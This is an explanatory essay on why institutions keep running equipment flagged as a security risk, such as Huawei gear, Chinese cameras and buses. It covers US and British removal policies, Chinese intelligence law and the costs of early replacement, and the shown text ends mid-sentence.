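# Why institutions keep running equipment they distrust, and what forces its removal

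## What makes equipment untrusted, and what authorities can do about it

Equipment is untrusted when an authority, such as a regulator or security agency, has flagged it as a security risk, whether or not anyone has shown a fault in it. Telephone networks, surveillance cameras and city buses all contain untrusted equipment. Owners often keep it running for years after the warning, partly because replacing it costs money and interrupts service, and partly because the warning may be only about what the supplier might do in the future.

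In 2012 a US congressional committee warned that the Chinese government could use equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network gear, for espionage. AT&T and other large carriers avoided Huawei, but many small ones bought from it. LHTC Broadband, an internet provider with 7,000 customers in Pennsylvania, bought several hundred thousand dollars' worth of Huawei optical equipment in 2014, and its chief, Jim Kail, was still praising the company's sales effort in The Wall Street Journal's *In U.S. Brawl With Huawei, Rural Cable Firms Are an Unlikely Loser* (2018). The South China Morning Post's *US telcos resigned to Huawei rip-and-replace law but want clarity* reports that LHTC later had to remove its Huawei gear or lose federal support. Congress provided money for such removals, but by mid-June 2026, five weeks after the main deadline, smaller carriers had certified only 53 of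 126 funded projects as complete, according to the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator.

Carriers did not always have clear instructions to avoid Huawei. Around 2010 Mike Kilgore, who ran the Montana carrier Nemont, wrote to Senator Jon Tester to ask whether buying from Huawei raised security concerns. "I was begging for them to say, 'No, don't buy it,'" he recalled in a New York Times report that appears in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei Ban Threatens Wireless Service in U.S. Rural Areas*. Kilgore said the senator's office saw no major problem, while a spokesman for Tester said an aide had told Kilgore to ask the FBI and other intelligence officials. Nemont bought from Huawei, whose price was 20 to 30 per cent below its competitors'.

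### Three meanings of "untrusted"

Equipment is sometimes called untrusted because it has a known defect, such as a bug or poor engineering, that an outsider could exploit. In February 2024, security researchers disclosed flaws in Eken doorbell cameras that let hackers watch video from private homes, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). Makers in any country can ship such flaws, and the normal remedy is a patch.

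A hidden function is more serious. It is a capability, such as a secret login, that someone deliberately built in and kept out of the documentation, and that someone else has found. It is usually called a "backdoor", though people also use that word for plain defects. The *NDAA Video Surveillance Ban / Blacklists Guide* (2020), from the surveillance trade publication IPVM, refers to "backdoor vulnerabilities" in cameras from the Chinese makers Hikvision and Dahua, and reports that the US Department of Homeland Security gave Hikvision's the worst possible severity rating. An unauthorised way in may look much the same whether a careless engineer or a malicious one left it there, so finding it does not establish intent.

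"Untrusted" can also describe the supplier. The product may have no known fault, but the worry is that somebody could force the company behind it to misuse its access. A high-risk supplier is one whose products a government restricts for that reason, whatever their quality. The British government's criteria, set out in a UK Parliament document, include the security laws of the supplier's home country, the supplier's relationship with the state there, and that state's capacity for offensive cyber operations. They also include engineering quality and continuity of supply, so the British label mixes evidence about products with political judgments. The European Commission likewise argues, in its proposal for a revised Cybersecurity Act, that supply-chain security now involves dependency and foreign interference as well as the technical security of the product.

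Most of the disputes are about supplier risk, because it is harder to settle than a defect. An engineer can demonstrate a defect and later demonstrate the repair, but supplier risk is a forecast of how a company would respond to an order it may never receive. A Huawei spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that no government had ever asked the company to spy on or sabotage another country. Even if that is true, the concern remains, because China's National Intelligence Law, as IPVM describes it, obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate" with the intelligence agencies when asked, and a supplier cannot change that law.

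To a buyer, the same argument can look like an accusation without evidence. Joe Franell, chief executive of Eastern Oregon Telecom, estimated that Huawei hardware had saved his company at least $150,000 on one project, and he declined to redo his business plan over "a rumor or an unsubstantiated allegation". He wanted proof of misconduct, but the officials were talking about leverage, which can exist without past misconduct and which past misconduct alone does not prove.

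### How a supplier keeps power over equipment after the sale

Much of the risk from a supplier arises after delivery, because modern equipment runs on software that the maker usually keeps changing. Before a device installs new code, it typically checks a digital signature, so whoever holds the signing key can decide what the device will run. Two makers of communications modules disagreed in their submissions to the FCC about who should count as a device's producer, but both focused on control of updates. Eagle Electronics, an American company, wanted to exempt foreign designs where a US party alone compiles, signs and delivers the updates and blocks every other update route. Telit Cinterion wanted the term to cover any company that signs firmware, runs the update servers or holds the keys.

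Remote maintenance gives a supplier a similar hold. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, had experts examine two electric buses inside a mountain, which blocked outside signals, and published the results in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. The three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL could not receive software over the air, but the new one from the Chinese maker Yutong could. Yutong could also reach the control system for the bus's battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus. The testers found no way for the cameras to send images out, so the danger on this bus was disruption, not video surveillance.

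Yutong disputes the conclusion. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says that updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Fortune (2025) cites a newspaper in which an unnamed spokesperson added that the company encrypts the data and uses it only to maintain and improve the vehicles. The two accounts are partly about different things, because Ruter described what the connection makes possible and Yutong described how it uses the connection.

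Suppliers have the same power over devices that depend on their servers or app, since whoever operates the servers may be able to see the data or shut off the service. Control of spare parts also gives the supplier power, though it takes effect more slowly. The telecom analyst Roger Entner warned in CircleID's *US Huawei Ban Threatens Internet Access in Rural Areas* (2019) that rural carriers without parts or software updates might have to replace whole networks. The carriers' own government was threatening to cut off that supply, so equipment can lose support without any hostile act by the supplier.

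Owners also cannot always make equipment safer by cutting its connection to the supplier, because the channel a hostile supplier would use also delivers the updates that keep other attackers out. When the FCC restricted new foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026, its existing rules would also have blocked security updates for routers already in people's homes. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) suspended that block the same day, until March 2027. In May the FCC extended the suspension to at least January 2029. *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026), from Tom's Hardware, attributes the extension to concern that blocking patches could itself create cybersecurity risks.

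The harm a supplier could do depends on where its equipment sits. A mobile network has a core, the central systems that route its traffic, and a radio access network, the masts and base stations that connect phones to the core. Someone who controls the core may be able to affect every customer, but a single base station serves only nearby phones. The US carrier Nemont had Huawei equipment in both parts of its network, and Huawei made over 70 per cent of its total equipment, according to Fierce Network's *Here are U.S. wireless carriers currently using Huawei equipment*.

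An owner also has to know who the supplier is, which white-labelling, the sale of one maker's product under another company's brand, hides. Twelve days after an FCC commissioner wrote to retailers about the Eken doorbells, a company named Converge Beauty obtained new FCC identification numbers for "electrically identical" cameras without submitting new tests, through a filing signed by Eken employees. The FCC concedes that it has no quick way to trace all the identical models once one of them proves insecure. Even when a product's brand is genuine, the owner may not know who supplied the chips inside it. In October 2026 the FCC used a new rule on components for the first time, blocking a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter because they contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon (Smalley 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*).

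Two AI products differ in how much they depend on their makers. An AI accelerator is a chip built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors, and like other hardware it depends on its maker for firmware and replacements. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run on their own machines. A downloaded copy runs without a connection to its developer, who cannot change it or switch it off. The remaining concern is what the developer put into the file, by accident or on purpose.

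### What authorities can do

Official measures differ most in whether they reach the installed base, meaning the flagged equipment already in use, or only new purchases.

| Measure | What it does | New purchases | Installed base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Advises users of a risk | Discourages them | Leaves it to the owner |
| Disclosure duty | Makes users or sellers declare the equipment | Makes them visible | Makes it visible |
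| Purchase ban | Stops new buying, import or approval | Stops them | Leaves it running, perhaps without spares |
| Use ban | Makes continued use unlawful, or a bar to contracts | Makes them pointless | Reaches it |
| Removal order | Requires owners to take equipment out by a date | Usually comes with a purchase ban | Reaches it directly |
| Paid removal | Covers some or all of the owner's costs | Pays for substitutes | Reaches it directly |

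For years, Britain relied on warnings. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised telecom operators on how to limit the risks from particular suppliers, but let the operators decide whether to follow the advice. The NCSC's technical director, Ian Levy, later called this arrangement unsustainable because operators that followed the advice put themselves at a commercial disadvantage. "Telecoms security doesn't pay," he wrote in a post reported by Tech Monitor. A competitor could ignore the advice and buy cheaper equipment.

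Section 889 of a 2018 US defence act combines three of the measures, as IPVM explains. Under its disclosure duty, contractors must declare whether they use equipment from five named Chinese companies, including relabelled products, and must report any they discover during a contract within one business day. A purchase ban has stopped federal agencies from buying the equipment since August 2019. Since August 2020, a use ban has also stopped them from contracting with any company that uses it, even for unrelated work, so a Japanese builder with Hikvision cameras in its Tokyo office cannot win a State Department contract.

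That use ban extends no further than the government's customers and suppliers. A company that wants no federal contracts can keep its cameras. The rule for federal grants is narrower and restricts only what the money buys. For example, a security firm with HiSilicon-based cameras in its own warehouse may still install other equipment at a mosque under a federal grant.

The clearest purchase ban came in June 2026. The FCC had refused new approvals for equipment from Huawei, ZTE and certain other suppliers since 2022, but shops could still sell models it had approved earlier. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026) prohibited the import and marketing of those older models. For Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, the ban covers only equipment for uses such as public safety and government facilities. People who already own the equipment may keep using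 it. FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026), from a Washington research institute that supported the ban, points out that operators need not replace equipment the regulator considers dangerous.

Even so, the ban will slowly reduce the amount of existing equipment in use. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, asked for an exemption for spare parts or, failing that, money to help users replace their equipment. The FCC refused, saying that allowing replacements in would defeat the ban's purpose. Owners can now run what they have until a part fails. Leaving equipment in place until its normal replacement date is usually called ageing out, and a shortage of parts may bring that date forward.

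A removal order sets a legal deadline for removing equipment. Britain moved towards one in 2020, when ministers proposed replacing advice and voluntary agreements with a power to limit and control operators' use of high-risk suppliers, according to the UK Government's *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020*. The power covers equipment already in networks as well as future purchases.

Authorities can also use public money to pay for removal. The American scheme, which carriers and officials call "rip and replace", reimburses the reasonable costs of removing, replacing and disposing of listed equipment. A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the violation must repay everything. The money reduces switching costs, which are everything a user pays or loses by changing supplier, including downtime and retraining. In 2019 Kilgore estimated that replacing Nemont's Huawei equipment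 would cost $50 million, or about $4,500 for each of its 11,000 customers. In Light Reading's *Amid Global Turmoil, Huawei Still Counts at Least One American Supporter*, JVT, another small carrier, estimated close to $5,000 per affected customer and objected that its existing network "does not need to be replaced".

### The two positions

Some people want the equipment removed because of who supplies it. They see the danger as a foreign state's power over the company, which no repair to the product can remove. Others would keep the equipment under controls, or use it until it is due for replacement, rather than scrap working systems over something that may never happen. Ruter chose controls. It is building firewalls around its buses, delaying incoming signals so that it can examine updates before they arrive, and tightening its requirements for future purchases.

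People can agree that a supplier is high-risk and still disagree about what to do with its equipment. *The Security of 5G* (2020), by the House of Commons Defence Committee, found Britain's high-risk label for Huawei fully justified. It also noted that, until new US sanctions in May 2020, official advice was that the risk from Huawei's presence in British networks could be managed. Much of the disagreement is about assurance, that is, whether testing, source-code review or inspection can show that a product does only what it should and will still do so after the next update. People also disagree about whether owners remove equipment once they learn what it is, and how much public money, legal orders and deadlines achieve when owners do not.

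## The case for removing equipment because of who supplies it

In 2012 the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees America's spy agencies, warned about Huawei and ZTE because Chinese law appeared to oblige both companies to help if Beijing wanted to use their systems maliciously. The committee had not concluded that either company had breached US national security. ZTE described this reasoning fairly when it complained, in a statement reproduced by Converge Digest, that the committee had focused "too narrowly on vendor locations not on equipment security".

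Australia acted on the same reasoning on 23 August 2018, before its carriers had opened commercial 5G services. Morrison and Fifield (2018), in *Government Provides 5G Security Guidance to Australian Carriers*, warned that a carrier might fail in its legal duty to protect its network if it used vendors "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government". Such directions are orders given without going through the courts. The two ministers named no company or country, but Malcolm Turnbull, the prime minister whose government made the decision, named Huawei and ZTE in *Preserving the Freedom of the Asia Pacific* (Turnbull, 2019). The decision worked mainly as a purchase ban because it dealt with networks that carriers were about to build.

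### Access, intent and timing

Simeon Gilding belonged to a team at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, that tried to find a safe way to use high-risk suppliers. In a January 2020 essay that appears in The Strategist's *Editors’ picks for 2020* (2020), he wrote that the team produced pages of security controls and concluded that none of them would stop a capable state from getting in through a supplier. The team then asked what its own agency could do if it could direct a company that supplied 5G equipment. "We concluded that we could be awesome, no one would know," Gilding wrote. He added that if anyone did find out, it would be too late to reverse billions of dollars of investment.

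The argument begins with access, which Gilding called the hardest part of hacking. An outsider usually has to find several unknown flaws and link them together, and a patch can undo the work. A supplier that maintains a network already has access, so a state that controls the supplier can get in with little effort. Gilding did not expect inspection to help, because the supplier can change the code in its next update. His colleagues' experience of breaking into networks makes his account more credible, but his essay doesn't describe the controls they tried, so outsiders cannot check whether they gave up too early.

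Carriers had previously managed the risk by keeping such suppliers out of the core. According to Mcguirk (2018), in *Spy chief wanted ban on China telecoms from Australian 5G*, Mike Burgess, who ran the directorate, argued that this would no longer work because 5G moves sensitive functions out of the core towards the base stations, so a threat in one part of the network becomes a threat to all of it. CISA, the American cyber agency, took the same view in *Edge vs. Core* (2020). Its British counterpart maintained that the distinction between core and edge "remains clear", in advice reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*. The disagreement matters more for secrecy than for continuity of service because, as Gilding pointed out, whoever controls the radio equipment can already cut off service in a 4G network. He worried about that more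 than about stolen data, which encryption can in theory protect.

Turnbull described a threat as capability combined with intent. Capability can take decades to develop, he said, but "intent can change in a heartbeat". A carrier cannot rebuild its network that quickly. The American removal programme was still less than half complete in June 2026, more than six years after Congress passed the law behind it. A country that waits for relations with the supplier's government to turn hostile will therefore still have the old equipment in place when they do. Bermingham reports in *Australia’s Huawei 5G ban is a ‘hedge’ against future Chinese aggression* that Turnbull called the Australian ban a "hedge against adverse contingencies".

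These officials worry most about harm during a crisis, when a hostile state has most to gain from shutting down its opponent's communications. Replacing the equipment would also be hardest then, because spare parts and updates from the old supplier would stop and all its other customers would be trying to buy from the same few competitors.

A government therefore has to decide before it has proof. A state saving its access for a war would have no reason to use it earlier, so the first proof might be the attack itself. Years of good behaviour by the supplier are weak evidence of safety, since a company that will receive a hostile order in 2030 looks the same today as one that never will. The reasoning is sound within its limits, but it leaves an innocent supplier with no way to clear itself.

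### What Chinese law adds

Advocates of removal often cite one statute, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), to argue that Beijing can direct a supplier. Article 7 imposes a duty to assist intelligence work, Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand help, and Article 10 covers their work abroad as well as at home. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

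In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017), Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese law enforcement, saw a shift from defence to offence. China's 2014 counterespionage law mostly required people to help catch foreign spies, whereas the new intelligence law required them to help China's own. Tanner found no clause that let a company refuse, no definition of "intelligence work", and no distinction between obstructing the intelligence agencies and failing to help them.

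Article 8 of the law requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect human rights, and Article 27 lets people report abuses. Huawei maintained that Chinese law gives the government no authority to make telecom companies install backdoors. The Financial Times reports that Zhang Yesui, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, said China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad. It also reports that Huawei sent American regulators a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Huawei's representatives in Poland cited a review by another firm, Clifford Chance, as an independent legal opinion, but Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* found a disclaimer in the review saying it was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

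Samantha Hoffman and Elsa Kania, in The Strategist's *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws*, accept that Huawei may be technically right about backdoors. They think the wording of China's laws matters less than the Communist Party's habit of placing its interests above the law. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from Sweden's national centre on China, similarly concludes that the intelligence law confirmed an existing practice. According to Carlsson, companies would find it just as hard to refuse the authorities without Article 7 because of who holds power in China. Carlsson adds that a Chinese parent company could pass instructions to its foreign subsidiaries, and could make compliance easier by appointing Chinese citizens as managers.

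If Carlsson is right, both sides have spent too much effort on the wording of Article 7. Huawei could win the argument about what it permits and remain just as exposed to pressure. The statute is useful evidence of what the Chinese state expects from companies, but poor evidence of how often it asks them to sabotage a foreign customer.

### The break-even probability

The case for removal comes down to an inequality. An owner, or the government acting for the country, should remove the equipment if

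p × L > C

Here p is the probability that someone misuses the equipment during its remaining life, L is the loss if that happens, and C is the extra cost of removing it now instead of at its normal replacement date. Removal is worth the money if p is greater than C/L, the break-even probability.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a network's flagged equipment has five years left, that removing it early would cost $100 million, and that an attack shutting it down in a crisis would cost the country $10 billion. Early removal is worth the money if the chance of such an attack over the five years is above 1 per cent ($100 million divided by $10 billion), or about 0.2 per cent a year. An advocate of removal can therefore make the case without showing that misuse is likely, as long as it is not extremely unlikely.

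The table gives the expected loss, p × L, for other invented values. Removal pays wherever the figure is above $100 million.

| Loss if misuse happens | Probability 0.3% | Probability 1% | Probability 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $6 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| $10 billion | $30 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| $50 billion | $150 million | $500 million | $1.5 billion |

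Nobody can measure the probability that a government will order a supplier to disable a foreign network. Insurers can estimate the risk of fire from thousands of past fires, but there is no comparable record of such orders. One official may put the probability at 3 per cent and another at 0.3 per cent. If the loss would be $10 billion, the first estimate justifies spending up to $300 million on removal and the second only $30 million, so the officials can reach opposite decisions. Neither can prove the other wrong by examining the equipment. The size of the loss is also a guess, and a large enough guess would justify removing almost any equipment.

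The value of p should also exclude attacks that would happen without the equipment. News emerged in late 2024 that Chinese hackers had broken into eight American telecom providers. Karl Bode wrote in Techdirt's *Congress Still Trying To Fund Plan To Rip Huawei Gear Out* (2024) that he had seen no evidence that Huawei equipment played any specific role. Suppose the probability of a $10 billion attack is 3 per cent with the flagged equipment and 2.5 per cent without it, because the attacker has other ways in. Removal then prevents an expected loss of only $50 million, half the cost of removal. Gilding would answer that access through a supplier takes far less effort than hacking and lasts longer. He also believed in 2020 that defenders had the advantage over the best hackers, but the 2024 intrusions make that harder to believe.

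The cost of exclusion is easier to estimate, but still disputed. A report that Oxford Economics wrote for Huawei estimated that excluding the company would cost Australia up to $12 billion in GDP by 2035. Gilding objected that he had seen no independent analysis, and that a proper one would also count the costs of keeping Huawei, including the security controls carriers would need and the risk of higher prices once Huawei had driven out its competitors. Counting either would lower the net cost of exclusion.

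A small carrier pays whatever part of the cost of new equipment the government does not reimburse, while most of the damage from a national shutdown would fall on everyone else. Keeping the old equipment can therefore make commercial sense for the carrier even when removing it would be worth the money for the country. This helps explain why warnings alone did so little, and why advocates of removal usually want a government order, public money, or both.

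### Why delay raises the bill

In a November 2026 report on Chinese AI models, the chairmen of the House Committee on Homeland Security and of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that Washington had waited too long to act on Huawei and ZTE. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment that small carriers had kept buying after the 2012 warning. The chairmen saw the same pattern with drones from the Chinese maker DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies were already using them by the time the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

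An installed base can grow quickly while governments argue about it. Huawei had announced sixty 5G contracts by October 2019, most of them for radio equipment, according to the Aspen Institute. By February 2020 it had ninety, almost half of them with European carriers (The Wilson Quarterly, 2020). Each new contract raises the cost of a later removal order and adds customers who will oppose it.

Delay does not explain the whole cost of removing the equipment in the United States. The estimate rose from $1.8 billion to $5.6 billion within a few years, according to Techdirt's *Surprise* (2022). Congress had already acted against the equipment by then, so new purchases can hardly account for the increase. The early estimate was probably too low.

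The growth argument also supports an early purchase ban better than it supports removing equipment that already works. Once purchases stop, the installed base stops growing. Each year the remaining equipment gets closer to its normal replacement date, which reduces both the extra cost of removing it and the time left for anyone to misuse it. Australia acted early, so its carriers could choose other suppliers before they had much 5G equipment to scrap.

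### The missing evidence

Huawei's main defence is that nobody has publicly shown that it built a backdoor on purpose. DW reported that Huawei's Australian arm denied being under Beijing's control and called the 2018 decision "unfair". China's foreign ministry accused Australia of ideological bias.

Some critics of the bans have no sympathy for Huawei. Bode calls it "terrible" in Techdirt and thinks it may well have helped China spy on Americans. But he notes that eighteen months of American investigation found nothing, and he wants officials who accuse the company to publish their evidence. Hoffman and Kania point to the African Union, where thieves took data from the headquarters over five years while Huawei was the main technology supplier. They say Huawei was negligent at best. The theft does not show that Huawei built a backdoor or knew data was being stolen.

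Bode also suspects commercial motives. He says that Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, used unproven spying allegations to win market share from Huawei. One congressional aide told a newspaper that competitors "gin up lawmakers who are already wound up about China". The charge fits Australia less well, because its government had no major 5G supplier of its own to protect. Turnbull counted four leading suppliers of 5G systems, two Chinese and two European, and complained that Australia and its closest intelligence allies had none. An American company could also lobby for a ban out of self-interest and still be right about the risk.

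Advocates of removal reply that a supplier's ability to do harm is reason enough, even without evidence of past misconduct. Hoffman and Kania ask whether it is prudent to let a company under such pressures build critical infrastructure, which a verdict of guilty or innocent would not settle. They do not claim that a backdoor exists, so their argument does not require proof of one.

Judging suppliers by capability alone, however, would exclude many of them. ECIPE's *5G and National Security*, from a Brussels trade-policy institute, traces the Australian rule to distrust between governments and compares the situation with that of American online services after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Bode makes a similar point about AT&T, which has worked closely with the NSA. A foreign government could use the Australian test to exclude American equipment,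 and Chinese officials have expressed suspicion of American AI chips. The test also applies to Western companies that operate in China. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese laws may compel the Chinese employees of American firms to help China's intelligence services.

To separate Huawei from all these companies, its opponents have to consider intent again. Gilding did so openly, citing China's large-scale hacking of foreign networks. There is also a legal difference. American companies have challenged their government's demands for information in court, while Tanner found no procedure for such lawsuits in the Chinese intelligence law. These are good reasons for an Australian official to assign a higher p to a Chinese supplier than to an American one. But they are still judgments about governments, and a Chinese official could use the same inequality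 and reach the opposite ranking. Turnbull's warning about how fast intent can change also applies to friendly governments.

Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (2025) told carriers that the 2018 position still stands and does not apply to any particular list of companies or countries. It also conceded that some exposure to foreign direction "may be unavoidable", because supply chains are global and only a few companies make certain components. It expects carriers to reduce the risk as far as they can, so some will keep running parts whose makers a foreign state could direct.

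## The case for keeping it under controls or letting it age out

People who oppose early removal hold two different views, which they often mix. The first is that an owner can keep untrusted equipment for as long as it works, with no end date, by keeping it away from sensitive functions, cutting its outside connections and monitoring it. The second is that the owner should stop buying from the high-risk supplier and let the existing equipment age out by a set date. The owner then accepts a few more years of risk, without relying on controls, because that costs less than scrapping working equipment.

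European telecom operators used both arguments in 2026 against the proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, which would give mobile operators 36 months to remove components from listed suppliers. On 15 September, seventeen chief executives, including those of Orange, Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica, published an open letter through their trade association, Connect Europe. The letter, *Correcting the course to support European Tech Leadership*, blamed "incoherent policy reforms" for putting Europe's control of its networks at risk. The executives warned that the removals could cost the sector up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026), though critics dispute that total. *China urges EU to avoid discriminatory restrictions* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the letter described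 this cost as a drain on the capital needed for fibre, 5G and 6G. The letter puts operators' investment at €64 billion a year, so a cost of €40 billion spread over three years would take about a fifth of it.

Two Austrian operators made similar statements in November to Xinhua, China's state news agency, which published them in *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026). Anja Tretbar-Bustorf of Magenta Telekom opposed "a blanket exclusion of individual manufacturers solely on the basis of their origin". She preferred security requirements, controls and certification, and pointed out that Austria's regulator had approved the components in Magenta's network. Petra Jakob of Drei said large-scale replacement would be "a multi-year project with considerable customer impact" and cost several hundred million euros. Both companies asked for "realistic transition periods" if removal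 became compulsory, which is closer to the argument for letting equipment age out.

The operators have an interest in the outcome. They know best how many masts they would have to visit, but that does not make them good judges of how much a shutdown would harm everyone else.

### Managing the risk in place

Britain's NCSC published detailed rules for living with a high-risk supplier in January 2020. It assumed that some attacks on telecom networks were certain to succeed, so it tried to limit what an attacker could reach. Its advice to operators included these rules:

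- Keep the supplier's equipment out of the functions that control everything else, such as the core, the management systems, the internet gateways and the systems used for police wiretaps.
- In 5G, let the supplier's equipment carry no more than 35 per cent of a network's traffic and occupy no more than 35 per cent of its base station sites. A similar cap applies to full-fibre broadband.
- Keep it away from certain sites that matter to national security.
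- Never use two high-risk suppliers in the same network.
- Use a high-risk supplier only under a mitigation plan that the NCSC itself has designed and oversees.

The cap was a compromise between the danger of relying too much on a high-risk supplier and the danger of having too few suppliers. In the break-even inequality, it reduces L, the loss if misuse happens. Suppose it cut the loss from a hostile shutdown from $10 billion to $3.5 billion. Spending $100 million on early removal would then be worthwhile only if the probability of misuse were above about 2.9 per cent, instead of 1 per cent. The real reduction could be smaller, because the remaining masts might not be able to carry everyone's traffic.

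Connect Europe and GSMA Europe (2026) say their precautions include access restrictions, regular security checks, tests of software upgrades and network segmentation, which divides a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the next. The two associations also treat the core differently from the radio access network. GSMA, the mobile operators' global trade body, made the same point in a statement for its European members: "Not all equipment elements are equally sensitive".

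Monitoring is more useful against spying than against sabotage. Stolen data has to leave the network, and the operator may notice it leaving, but code that waits for a date and then shuts down a base station sends nothing beforehand. Blocking the supplier's remote access does not help if the code arrived in an earlier update. An operator needs enough equipment from other makers to keep part of the service running during such an attack.

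Connect Europe and GSMA Europe call dependence on a single vendor the most significant risk to their sector and warn that excluding suppliers would increase it. Yet some large operators already depend on one supplier. Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has argued against Chinese equipment for years, says in its *Fact-Check* that Vodafone relies entirely on Huawei in the Czech Republic, Greece, Hungary and Romania, and that the high-risk share is 100 per cent for Deutsche Telekom, Magenta's parent, in Austria. If those figures are right, these networks are far above the level at which the NCSC thought the risk manageable.

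The British plan also needed Huawei's cooperation, but within months of publishing the plan, the NCSC found that Huawei might be unable to cooperate. On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions to restrict Huawei's supply of chips and other items made with American technology. Huawei's products for the British market went through an evaluation centre in Banbury. Huawei's British arm owned the centre, so the sanctions applied to it too. As the NCSC understood the new rule, Huawei could no longer send the centre affected products, or their designs and compiled software. The NCSC concluded that its mitigation strategy was "not viable" while that restriction lasted.

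The NCSC tried to solve the immediate problem by moving the centre into a separate company. But it also expected Huawei to change its products. Huawei could redesign them around other companies' processors, which the NCSC thought risky given the firm's record in software engineering, or make chips without American tools, which the NCSC called "a truly Herculean task". Either way, the inspectors would face new products, and perhaps new design tools, that nobody outside the company had tested. In July the NCSC excluded new 5G equipment that Huawei had adapted to the sanctions from its plan and told operators not to buy it. The plan still covered equipment already in use.

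A third country's decision undermined an arrangement between Britain and the supplier. An owner who relies on controls therefore has to consider whether the supplier will remain able, as well as willing, to cooperate.

The NCSC judged that the risks from ZTE equipment in Britain's existing networks "cannot be mitigated", according to Computer Weekly. It explained that protection against interference through one vendor's equipment depends largely on having other vendors' equipment in place. Someone also has to make operators apply controls, and Britain's advisory system did not.

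### Why switching is expensive

Paul Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) distinguishes the costs of making a change, the costs of learning to use a new product, and the costs that suppliers create, for example through loyalty discounts. A customer for whom switching would cost $1 million will rationally stay with the old supplier even when a rival's offer is $900,000 better. Joseph Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007) describes how suppliers may offer bargains to win customers and charge more once those customers are locked in. Huawei's low price to Nemont, the Montana carrier, could have been such a bargain. It could equally have come from efficiency or state support, and the price alone would not show which.

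For a telephone company, much of the cost of removal comes from parts that have to work together. GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026), which seven operator groups paid for, includes the cost of base stations, core systems, management software, fibre terminals, optical equipment and microwave links. It leaves out antennas, batteries and cabinets, although it notes that operators would have to replace some of those too. Early 5G networks also relied on 4G radios, and the two often worked properly together only when the same company made both. A carrier that wanted a new 5G supplier might therefore have to replace its 4G equipment too.

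A crew then has to visit each site, which may require the landlord's permission, a crane and a dry day, and switch to the new radio without leaving a gap in coverage. Strand Consult estimates that replacing Huawei's 5G radio equipment in Germany would cost about €50,000 per site. At that price, 4,000 sites would cost €200 million, so even using a critic's estimate, Drei's "several hundred million euros" for several thousand sites is not obviously inflated.

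The cost per customer varies widely. GSMA Intelligence estimates an EU average of €30 to €42 per mobile connection, whereas Nemont estimated about $4,500 per customer. The gap is partly because the European average includes people whose networks contain little or no flagged equipment, and partly because of population density. The crew and radio for a mast cost much the same in Montana as in a city, but the Montana mast may serve only a few people rather than thousands.

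Engineers who have spent ten years with one maker's tools must learn another's. They also have to rewrite the procedures for handling alarms, faults and upgrades, and mistakes are likely while they run both systems side by side. Connect Europe commissioned the British firm Assembly Research to study the effects. *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout*, an article in Science and Technology Daily, another Chinese state newspaper, reports that, according to the study, replacement could cause delays, dropped calls and weaker indoor coverage, with particular dangers for hospitals and emergency services.

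Strand Consult responds by citing Denmark, where two of the three mobile networks once relied on high-risk suppliers and 5G service is now among the best in Europe. The Danish case is good evidence that replacing the equipment doesn't cause lasting damage. It is weaker evidence about what customers experienced during the replacement, or what would happen if operators in many countries had to replace equipment at once.

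If operators all replaced their equipment at once, crews and substitute equipment would be harder to get. GSMA Intelligence expects the exclusion of high-risk suppliers to raise prices by 24 per cent for mobile equipment, 19 per cent for fixed networks and 10 per cent for the transport networks that link them. It treats the exclusion like a merger, estimating which remaining suppliers would pick up the lost sales and using their profit margins to work out how far they could raise prices. The method does not allow for new competitors. Strand Consult replies that the number of major radio suppliers has fallen from more than twenty to a handful over two decades while prices have generally declined. But electronics usually get cheaper anyway, so the decline does not show what prices would have been with more suppliers.

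Nearly all these costs fall on the operator, usually on the department that runs the network. The security team that wants the equipment out may have no budget for replacing it. A network manager who spends the money will have to explain missed coverage targets and can't show that the replacement prevented an attack. The same problem affects voluntary controls, as the NCSC's Ian Levy complained.

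### What waiting saves

At the normal replacement date the owner has to buy new equipment and send out crews anyway, so the extra cost of changing supplier is much lower. Before then, the cost of replacing equipment early is mainly the cost of spending the money sooner:

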